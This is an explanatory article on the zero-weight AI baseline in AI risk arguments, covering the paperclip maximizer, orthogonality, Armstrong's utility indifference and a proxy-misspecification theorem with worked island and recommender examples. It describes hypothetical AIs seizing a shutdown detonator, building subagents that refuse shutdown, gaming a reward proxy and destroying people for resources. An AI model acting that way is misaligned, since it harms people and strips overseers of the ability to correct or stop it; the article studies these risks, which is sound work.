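# An AI that gives human welfare zero weight, as a baseline for arguments about misalignment

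## Where the idea came from and what it is for

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence start from an AI that gives human welfare zero weight, neither valuing it nor opposing it. The usual example is an AI that ranks possible futures only by how many paperclips they contain. It treats people as it treats iron ore and sunlight, as matter and energy it could use to make more paperclips, and any harm to them is a by-product. Writers on AI risk use this case as a baseline. They ask what such an AI would do, and then what would change if the weight were not zero.

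An agent's *objective* is whatever it is trying to bring about. Theorists often write the objective as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. For the paperclip AI, the number is the count of paperclips. It would prefer a future with a trillion and one paperclips and nobody alive to one with a trillion paperclips and eight billion people living well. If both futures had the same number of paperclips, it would have no preference between them.

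This AI values paperclips for their own sake (*final value*) and values wire, factories and electricity only as means to something else (*instrumental value*). People can have instrumental value too. An AI that still depends on human engineers to repair its factories has good reason to keep those engineers healthy, and for a while its conduct might look a lot like concern for them.

A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims differ from those its designers or users meant it to have. The term covers much more than indifference to human welfare. An AI that hated people would be misaligned, and so would one that loved them and was overprotective in ways nobody had asked for. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Ethical Issues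 in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

### From hostile machines to indifferent ones

The early texts all reject the fictional image of the robot. In the play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial servants rise up in anger and kill most of humanity. Skynet in the *Terminator* films is a later example.

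Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), took on this tradition at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which asked how to build an AI whose behaviour humans would roughly call friendly. He noted that writers cast AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, and he traced these roles to the storytellers' own social instincts. An AI did not evolve among rivals and friends as humans did, so intelligence does not automatically bring selfishness, retaliation or political revolt. One of the contrasts he drew at the outset was "safe or uncaring", which already allows for a machine that fails people without hostility.

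The same book contains an early version of the catastrophe, though Yudkowsky was then inclined to resist it. A sceptic imagines that an AI has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. (Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had suggested a similar story.) Yudkowsky replied that the story is persuasive only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, recognises the outcome as unfriendly, and that the problem might not arise if engineers could build an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction.

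Three years later, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and ends up with a utility function it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Another AI, whose users press a reward button when it pleases them, fills the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing total reward. Nobody in either example meant any harm. Yudkowsky was criticizing people who debated which values a superintelligence should have before anyone knew how to give it any. Until someone solved that technical problem, he wrote, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

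Yudkowsky mentioned a paperclip maximizer on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, and Bostrom put the example into print the same year. Bostrom first uses it to illustrate the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its sole goal, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the example to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The choice of paperclips was deliberate. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a collectively written entry on the thought experiment, they suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional charge, unlike winning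 wars or curing cancer.

Bostrom warned against complacency about an AI's starting motivations, but he conceded that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding correct answers. The designers would still have to specify what the machine cares about. So the paperclip AI may understand perfectly well why people think it wrong to dismantle them, without sharing that view. Despite these concerns, Bostrom thought that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could then help against other dangers such as nanotechnology in warfare.

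The sentence that most people remember comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." People usually quote this without mentioning that the passage concerns an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky argued that such power is fatal to people unless the AI takes into account how its arrangements affect living things. The danger requires both indifference and enormous capability, so a thermostat, which is also indifferent to people, is not a threat.

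The chapter also had a new opponent, the AI research community. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that friendly AI was so far from anyone's mind there that nobody noticed it was missing. He ended with a comparison to the natural world, which he called "not cruel, but indifferent". A medieval peasant with tuberculosis had no means of curing it, and died even though nothing wished him ill. When Yudkowsky announced the chapter, he asked people who had linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead, so the 2008 formulation became the official introduction to his views.

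He later restated the point in economists' terms, in a list of propositions he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. A paperclip maximizer can hurt you without hating you, because leaving you alive has an opportunity cost when your atoms could be made into paperclips. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found some of the surrounding jargon hard to assess.

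### Would a clever machine be kind?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, a machine would not necessarily come to care about people just because it was sufficiently intelligent. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom's examples include an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever.

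Bostrom again blamed anthropomorphism for people's difficulty in believing this, and he borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Covers of old pulp magazines showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, implying that a creature with a wholly separate evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom added that an AI could be stranger than such an alien. Any evolved creature will probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, and a social one may also care about reputation or resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these things at all.

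The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom tested it on a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because he needed only the possibility that the man could be an excellent planner, and nothing in the description rules that out.

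David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, moral knowledge alone would not make the paperclip AI kind. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, however. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them fully. Or it could grasp them and have a standing desire strong enough to override that motivation.

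He allowed a few exceptions, though they hardly apply to the paperclip AI. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

The orthogonality thesis is robust, but it only concerns what is possible. If "intelligence" means only skill at finding means to ends, it is not very surprising that it can serve almost any end. Someone who hopes that clever machines will be kind can accept all of this and still argue that the ways people actually build them tend to leave some kindness in them. The thesis doesn't address that argument. Bostrom thought a pi-calculating superintelligence would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values, but this is a separate judgement about engineering, and it could be wrong even if the thesis is true.

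Bostrom paired orthogonality with a second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. He also warned that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people only as a means to that goal. If it came to expect more digits from destroying people, its behaviour would change immediately, without any change in its goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses and the paperclip example to a much larger readership.

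### Why zero

An AI that gives human welfare zero weight lets a theorist argue that powerful AI could be dangerous without assuming that it is hostile or benevolent. If she started with a machine that hates people, critics would ask who would build such a thing, and the discussion would turn to that. Starting with a benevolent machine would more or less assume the danger away. With zero weight, any harm has to come from the AI's pursuit of other goals. Stephen Hawking compared this to someone who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project without any malice toward the ants.

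Assuming zero weight also forces the theorist to supply a motive for harm. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter calls skipping this step the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that does not mean the future will be full of them, because minds have motives and do not simply do whatever they are able to do. Likewise, showing that a superintelligence *could* wipe people out does not show that it would. The famous sentence about atoms supplies a motive by saying that the AI can use the atoms people are made of for something else.

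Conclusions about an AI that gives human welfare zero weight partly carry over to other weights. An AI that slightly dislikes people has all the indifferent AI's reasons for taking their resources, plus the dislike itself. Strong hatred is harder to predict, since an AI that wanted people to suffer might keep them alive. For positive weights, zero is the natural starting point for asking how much an AI would have to care about people before it chose to spare humanity.

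None of this makes zero weight likely. If an AI's regard for people comes from a messy process that could leave it slightly positive or slightly negative, exactly zero would be an unlikely result. If the AI instead acquires a goal that doesn't involve people, it will give their welfare zero weight unless someone intervenes. Which account fits real systems depends on how AIs acquire their objectives, and the neatness of the paperclip example isn't evidence for either.

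### The conditional and its antecedent

Two claims therefore need separate support. The *conditional* is that if a sufficiently powerful AI gives human welfare zero weight, disaster for people follows. Its *antecedent* is that such an AI would give human welfare zero weight. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might accept that an indifferent superintelligence would be lethal but expect real ones to care somewhat about people. Someone else might expect real ones to be indifferent but think they would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

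Probabilities make the division plain. Write *Z* for "powerful AI gives people zero weight" and *D* for disaster. Then

P(*D*) = P(*D* given *Z*) × P(*Z*) + P(*D* given not-*Z*) × P(not-*Z*).

If, to use invented numbers, disaster is 95% likely given indifference and indifference is 10% likely, the first term is 9.5%. Even a perfect argument that indifference leads to disaster could raise that term only to 10%. It would not address the second term, which is the probability of disaster from AIs that are not indifferent.

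In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI set out to explain why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all life that began on Earth. His main reasons were that people occupy resources and might build rival AIs. In the comments he acknowledged, for the third time and "with some exasperation", that this does not by itself show that people will probably die from AI. A key further step is that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Soares did not argue for that step there, though he believes something close to it. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as its abilities grow, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

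The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this left out the main point of disagreement, which is whether an AI would be completely indifferent to people. He thought sparing people would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a very faint preference about them, for or against, would decide what it did. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought literal indifference was a less likely cause than war between AI systems, threats and killing by weaker AIs during the takeover, or AI preferences that happen to conflict with human survival. In the formula, most of the danger he describes comes from the second term.

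Another commenter argued that writers mislead audiences when they present the conditional in a way that sounds like a forecast of near-certain death, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared this to a climate activist announcing that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge but added a statement at the top of the post to clarify which question he was answering.

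## What it means to give human welfare zero weight

Economists can represent how much one person cares about others with a single number. For experiments where several players receive money, they assume that each player adds her own payoff to some multiple of what the others receive, and chooses whatever makes the sum largest. A player whose multiple is positive is altruistic, one whose multiple is negative is spiteful, and one whose multiple is zero maximises only her own money. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) lists a version of this model that Ledyard published in 1994. Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998) uses such a weight and estimates from laboratory bargaining games how it varies across the population.

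The same sum describes an AI if its other aims take the place of the player's own money:

U = G + w·H

In the formula U = G + wH, U is the number the AI gives to an outcome, G measures how well the outcome serves everything else the AI wants, H measures how well people fare, and w is the weight on human welfare. For the paperclip AI, G is the number of paperclips. Suppose H counts years of healthy human life. An AI with w = 1,000 would give up to 1,000 paperclips to add one such year to the world. An AI with w = 0 would give up none, and the formula becomes U = G. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) defines misalignment more narrowly than usual, calling a superintelligence misaligned if it "assigns zero weight to human welfare".

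The size of w is meaningless without the units of H. If H counts days of healthy life instead of years, a weight of 1,000 becomes about 2.7, though the AI behaves exactly the same. A weight of zero stays zero in any units, and a positive weight stays positive.

The definition also works without numbers. If two outcomes are equal in G, a *zero-weight AI* never prefers one because people fare better or worse in it. This version is more general than the formula, which assumes that the AI trades paperclips against human welfare at a constant rate. A real agent might care about people only until they reach a decent standard of living, or only once it has its first trillion paperclips. Its weight would be positive in some situations and zero in others, so it would not be a zero-weight AI.

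An AI could use human welfare only to break ties between outcomes it otherwise values equally. No positive weight w describes this AI, because it would never give up a paperclip, or the smallest chance of one, for anybody's sake. But it isn't a zero-weight AI either, because its ranking of outcomes depends partly on how people fare. Exact ties are rare, so its concern for people would seldom change what it does, but whether it has any concern is a separate question.

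People can also disagree about what H measures. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) is about how AI models treat one another, but its definitions also apply to people. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for those others' own sake, whether or not they are useful. Welfare consists of good and bad experiences on some theories and of getting what one wants on others. An AI that cared only about experiences might put a mountaineer into a blissful sleep, while one that cared about preferences would let her climb and get cold. The paperclip AI gives zero weight to both, so the baseline doesn't depend on which theory is right.

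### Zero weight and zero level

People sometimes say that the paperclip AI values human beings at zero. If this meant that the AI assigns a utility of 0 to a world full of people, it would tell us almost nothing about the AI, because utility has no natural zero point. If someone adds 50 to the utility of every outcome, the expected utility of every action also rises by 50 (the probabilities add up to one), and the AI makes the same choices as before.

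Suppose two outcomes each contain ten paperclips. In the first, people flourish and human welfare, H, is 5. In the second, everyone is dead and H is 0. An AI that gives human welfare a weight of w = 2 assigns these outcomes utilities of 20 and 10. Subtracting 20 from every utility changes them to 0 and −10. The AI now values the flourishing world at zero, but it still prefers that world and would give up nearly all ten paperclips to get it. An AI that gives human welfare zero weight assigns both outcomes a utility of 10. The definition of zero weight refers to this equality, which holds whatever constant is added to both utilities.

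The zero point of H doesn't affect the AI's choices either, because adding a constant k to H adds the same amount, w·k, to the value of every outcome.

A definition that avoids levels therefore has to compare differences. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives one for an AI that doesn't care about its own existence. Take two states of the world, s and s′, which differ only in whether the AI is running. The AI is indifferent to its own existence if, for every such pair,

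U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Any preference the AI has between s and s′ comes entirely from its goal. If s and s′ differ instead in how people fare, the same equation gives w = 0. Mao builds a much more ambitious safety proposal on this definition and supports it with measurements of the wording of AI-generated texts, which are weak evidence of what a system prefers. The definition is still useful, partly because Mao is explicit that an AI that meets it may keep itself running if it judges that shutting down would hinder its goal.

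### Usefulness, ignorance, hostility, conflict and shutdown

An AI that gives human welfare zero weight places no final value on it, but may still find people useful. Mao allows the same for self-preservation. In Thompson's example, a paperclip AI needs zinc that people own, so it has a reason to deal with them. That reason enters the calculation through G and disappears if the AI finds zinc elsewhere. Whether such reasons would protect anyone for long is a separate question. An AI that gave human welfare positive weight would have some reason to help even a person who was of no use to it.

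It can be very hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it cares about human welfare or gives it zero weight. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model may share resources with an agent that can offer nothing in return because it sees the sharing as a step towards some larger goal. It may also have a general aversion to anything that looks like harm, without any concern for the one who would suffer it. They therefore call what they measure *apparent* welfare regard. To find out whether the regard is genuine, we would need to know what the model would do if these other explanations didn't apply.

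Ignorance is easier to separate from zero weight, at least in principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes an AI that harms people because it doesn't properly understand the context from one that turns them into paperclips because it does not prioritise human life. Suppose two AIs each release a gas from a factory without knowing it is poisonous. Once they find out, the AI that gives human welfare positive weight has a reason to stop, but the zero-weight AI has one only if the deaths interfere with production. Before the accident, the first AI would have been willing to use some resources to find out whether the gas was safe to breathe. The zero-weight AI would do so only if the information helped with its other aims. It might still learn a great deal about human welfare, because predicting or manipulating people requires knowing what makes them happy and what they fear.

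A hostile AI gives human welfare a negative weight, so it would give up some paperclips to make people worse off, which a zero-weight AI would never do. The difference matters most when two plans produce the same number of paperclips and only one of them kills anybody. The hostile AI would pick the deadly plan, while the zero-weight AI might pick either. People therefore shouldn't assume that a zero-weight AI would spare them, even when doing so wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips.

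A zero-sum conflict can make a zero-weight AI look hostile. In such a conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses, so G + H is constant. Maximising G then means minimising H, and an indifferent AI will do what a hateful one would do. But the conflict is a feature of the situation and doesn't show what weight the AI gives human welfare. Two friends can play chess, a zero-sum game, without disliking each other, and two charities can compete for the same donation although both care deeply about the poor. Conversely, when Thompson's AI buys zinc at a price that suits both sides, everyone gains even though w is still zero.

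Giving human welfare zero weight is most easily confused with "indifference" as a technical term, which refers to a property that some researchers want to build into AI systems. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. A clever AI that planned to turn would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong's remedy is to choose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that will set off the explosives if it comes out one way, and to adjust the AI's utility function so that it expects to do equally well whichever way the event comes out.

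Suppose that just before the measurement the AI expects a utility of 100 if it survives and 5 if it is blown up. Armstrong subtracts 5 from the utility of every outcome in which the explosion is triggered, then adds 100. Those outcomes now also average 100, so the AI has nothing to gain by interfering with the explosives. Adding a constant to *every* outcome would not change what the AI does, but this adjustment does because it applies only to some of them. Armstrong intended the method to work even when nobody understands the rest of the utility function, and it does.

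Utility indifference makes an AI indifferent to one event and leaves its other preferences unchanged. An AI with Armstrong's correction gives human welfare the same weight relative to paperclips as its original utility function did, whether that weight was 1,000 or zero. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) extend the idea well beyond explosives. In one of their examples, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it starts giving wristbands to everybody, including teenagers. They propose making the robot indifferent to whether a customer has a wristband, so that it no longer gains by handing out extra ones.

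These methods have known weaknesses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that an AI with a version of utility indifference may still avoid situations where people could press its shutdown button, or may turn itself into an agent without one. Making the AI exactly indifferent does not fully solve this, because it then often has no definite preference about which action to take. *Human Control* (2023) adds that such an AI does not prepare for the possibility that people will tell it to shut down, so it may build subagents that refuse to. Researchers study this kind of indifference to make AI safer, and an AI that is indifferent to its own shutdown could still be devoted to human beings.

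### Approval, smiles and workers

Some objectives constantly refer to people and still give their welfare zero weight. Consider an AI that wants approval buttons pressed as many times as possible. As long as human users hold the buttons and are hard to fool, the AI will probably try to please them. By the definition, it still gives their welfare zero weight, because if the number of presses is the same, it has no preference between a future where contented users press the buttons and one where a machine presses them while the users starve.

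It is less clear whether an AI gives human welfare zero weight if it wants people to *really* approve, knowing everything it has done. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, this aim overlaps with human welfare, so the AI gives at least part of H some weight, but it might give H none if welfare consists only of experiences. A designer who says that an AI "wants human approval" could mean that it wants either the signal of approval or the attitude behind it, and an AI that wanted only the signal would have no objection to faking it.

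Yudkowsky's AI that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces is a plainer case, because pictures of smiles do not require anyone to be happy, or even alive. If the example were changed so that only living human faces counted, the AI's goal would require living people, and it would presumably find some way to hold their mouths in a smile. It would then give weight to a fact about human bodies but still none to human welfare.

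A zero-weight AI that keeps people alive as workers might treat them fairly well for as long as it needs them. If robots could do the same work with the same resources, the AI would be indifferent between keeping the workers and replacing them. If the robots needed even slightly fewer resources, it would replace the workers. What happened to them afterwards would matter to it only if they were in the way or useful for something else.

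### A utilitarian AI would use the atoms too

The hardest case for the definition is an AI that cares only about welfare. A strict total utilitarian wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, counting every sentient being equally. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* argues that such an AI has something important in common with the paperclip maximizer (nicknamed "Clippy"). Utilitarianism doesn't hate you either, he writes, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". It would use them for *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Philosophers often imagine hedonium as running on very efficient computers, and human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement.

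As an invented example, suppose that the Earth's resources can support either 8 billion people or 800 billion digital minds, with one unit of welfare each. A strict utilitarian AI with enough power would switch to the digital minds, even if that required killing everyone now alive. It would count the deaths as a loss of 8 billion units, outweighed by the gain of 800 billion.

This AI does not give human welfare zero weight, because if the digital minds do equally well in two futures and people do better in one of them, it prefers that one. The formula gives human welfare, H, the same weight as the welfare of any other being, but the welfare of all the other beings, which belongs in G, can grow much larger. People's survival counts for this AI only as far as it adds to the total, so it will sacrifice them whenever their resources would produce more welfare elsewhere.

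Carlsmith says only that utilitarianism has this implication in theory and given enough power. Utilitarians often reply that agents who follow firm rules against killing produce better results in the long run than agents who calculate case by case. This reply has some force for humans, who make mistakes and need other people's trust. It is less reassuring about an AI that nobody could resist, because the case for the rule still depends on its consequences.

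AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a related charge against people who work at AI companies. The essay claims that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism and might accept a risk of human extinction in exchange for a universe full of blissful AIs. It notes that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre in Oxford, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life including AIs, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If humans died out and happy AIs spread through the universe, that would be an hx-risk come true but not an x-risk. The distinction is real, and the essay is right that strict utilitarianism leads to accepting such a trade. Its case about what anyone intends is much weaker. It rests largely on personal connections, public remarks and one researcher's estimate of opinion in the field, and the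 essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

### Welfare, people and these people

The utilitarian AI shows that "it cares about human welfare" can describe several different objectives. One AI might give weight to welfare wherever it occurs. Another might give weight to human welfare in particular, without minding which humans enjoy it. A third might give weight to the welfare of the people who are alive now. They come apart when somebody offers to replace the present population with beings who would be happier:

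| What the AI gives weight to | Would it replace everyone with happier digital minds? | Would it replace everyone with happier new humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, whoever has it | Yes | Yes |
| Human welfare, whichever humans have it | No | Yes |
| The welfare of people now alive | No | No |
| Paperclips only | No preference | No preference |

The table assumes that the replacement does not set back the AI's other aims and that it increases the relevant total. Most people who ask whether an AI would spare humanity have the third row in mind. They want to know what would happen to themselves and their children, and it would not console them much to hear that other humans, or other minds, would be better off.

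The first kind of impartiality can even make misalignment look unimportant. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* sets out a prima facie argument that utilitarians shouldn't care much about technical work on aligning AI with human preferences, since AIs with other preferences could satisfy those instead. That argument won't persuade someone who cares about the people now alive. AI Frontiers recommends greater partiality, weighting each individual's welfare by how closely connected one is to them, as parents do with their children. The formula would then need a separate w for every person. This approach suits human families better than machines, because an AI might be more closely connected to other AIs than to any of us.

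Giving weight to the right people is not enough if the AI counts the wrong part of their welfare. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell of an AI whose task is to minimise human suffering. This AI gives enormous weight to suffering and none to the good things in life. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, it does best by ending the human race as soon as possible.

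Carlsmith thinks that ordinary niceness includes something that sums of welfare leave out. If someone does not want to die, a nice agent treats this as a reason in itself not to kill them, even when it could kill them and has other uses for their atoms. He thinks that preferences should have some weight of their own, alongside respect for boundaries such as people's bodies and property. But he doesn't think other people's preferences should be the only thing an agent gives weight to, partly because some people are sadists. He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips and fill their own backyards with them, while obeying the law and treating their neighbours kindly. Nobody would need to fear these people the way people fear the paperclip AI.

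If we remove the kindness from Carlsmith's example and keep only the obedience to law, we get an AI that wants paperclips and also wants, for its own sake, never to break a rule against killing or theft. Both aims belong in G. This AI would give human welfare zero weight, yet it might be safe to live alongside as long as the rules were good and it found no loopholes. So a zero-weight AI's other aims may still keep it from harming people. The paperclip AI is dangerous partly because its aims include no such rule.

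If the weight is positive, the outcome depends on what the AI counts as human welfare. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that caring is not a single scale from a little to a lot. An AI might want to preserve humans but edit them first, much as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. It might want "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might count all animals almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Each of these AIs gives positive weight to something that its designers might have mistaken for H. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations rather than predictions, and do not show how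 likely such distortions are.

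## How an objective can leave people out

An AI can give human welfare zero weight simply because its designer left people out of the objective, even if the designer cares a great deal about them. If a company scores a robot by how many boxes it moves, nothing else in the building counts toward the score. In the formula U = G + wH, the company has written down G and left out H, which has the same effect as setting w to zero.

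*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) warned that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about one of those variables. Stuart Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a conversation on the website Edge in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that talk of dangerous machines added "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field.

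The AI pushes the omitted variables to extremes because it can use them to improve the ones in its objective. In the tiny smiley face example, the omitted variable is size. *Edge instantiation*, an article about this tendency, points out that the solution with the most smiles has the smallest ones, so the tiny faces are not a random misreading of the request.

Russell was right to qualify his claim with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is "not immediately obvious". It is probably true if the AI pushes the variables in its objective to values that would never occur naturally. If the AI only needs ordinary values, it may leave everything else more or less alone. A factory trying to break the world record for widgets might want its neighbours' land, but a factory filling a normal order probably wouldn't.

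Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied the idea to ordinary machine learning. They avoided superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. In their example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment, they wrote, "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent with such an objective may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

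The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but she is unlikely to think of everything else the robot could damage, such as the walls or an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues also argued that because people have arranged their surroundings roughly to suit themselves, a change that ignores their preferences is more likely to make things worse than better. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment for such side effects, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent can do irreversible damage on the way to its goal. *Be Considerate* (2021) cites a grimmer example from Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands in its way.

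### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of omission is certain to end badly. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The person's utility, U(s), goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.

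The attributes all draw on a limited resource. A function C(s) describes how much of the resource each state s uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C increases with every attribute, so once the resource has run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b.

The person can change the world only through a robot. She gives it a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for her own but includes only J of the L attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody could list everything she cares about. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it forever if there is no limit.

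Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

This result need not be bad for the person, because the floor might be quite comfortable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. The theorem requires that, for every u, the set of possible states that give the person a utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world keeps changing in the same direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or unacceptable to the person.

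Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. Pick any level of utility u, however low, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any attribute it omits. If the floor of that attribute is low enough, the robot will eventually drive the person's utility down to u or below. (If the robot makes uneven progress, her utility may recover from time to time, but it keeps falling back.)

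The proof uses the same swap as before. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states where the person has a utility of at least u. If the omitted attribute is above its floor in that state, the robot can reduce it a little more and increase a named one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state that gives the person at least u. A robot that raises the proxy far enough therefore has to push her below u, whatever algorithm it uses.

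Diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resource it uses. If each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the person gets more of it, increasing one attribute at the expense of the others must eventually make her worse off. Most things people care about plausibly work like this.

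### An island with two attributes

Suppose an island has 50 square kilometres of land for factories and farms. Let x be the area of factories and y the area of farms, so x + y is at most 50 and neither is negative. The islanders have a utility of √x + 2√y. They like the goods that factories make, but they need food more, and both have diminishing returns. They build an AI whose objective is x alone, so L is 2 and J is 1.

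| Factories (km²) | Farms (km²) | AI's score | Islanders' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 15.0 |
| 41 | 9 | 41 | 12.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 7.1 |

At first the AI does what the islanders hoped for. They are best off with 10 square kilometres of factories, but the AI's objective gives it no reason to stop there, so it keeps building until no farms are left. The last figure understates the damage because it includes 7.1 for factory goods that nobody would be alive to use.

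Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example with four attributes. The designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

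Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the algorithm raises the first two equally and lets the other two fall equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then drops to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In the paper's own simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

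### Changing the conditions

The theorem depends on the attributes competing. If every square kilometre of factories instead needed workers who eat the produce of one square kilometre of farms, the AI would stop at 25 of each. The islanders would then be exactly as well off as they were at the start, for as long as the AI needed them as workers.

If factories could stand only on bare rock and farms only on soil, the AI would gain nothing by taking farmland, and the swap in the proof would not work. It would also lose nothing by paving the farms, but it would have no reason to. The model assumes that every resource people use could also serve the AI's objective. How much of the world a powerful AI would find a use for is a separate question.

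Compactness can fail too. If the islanders valued factories and farms equally and without diminishing returns, as few people would, their utility would be x + y. It would stay at 50 however the AI divided the land, so leaving farms out of the objective would not harm them.

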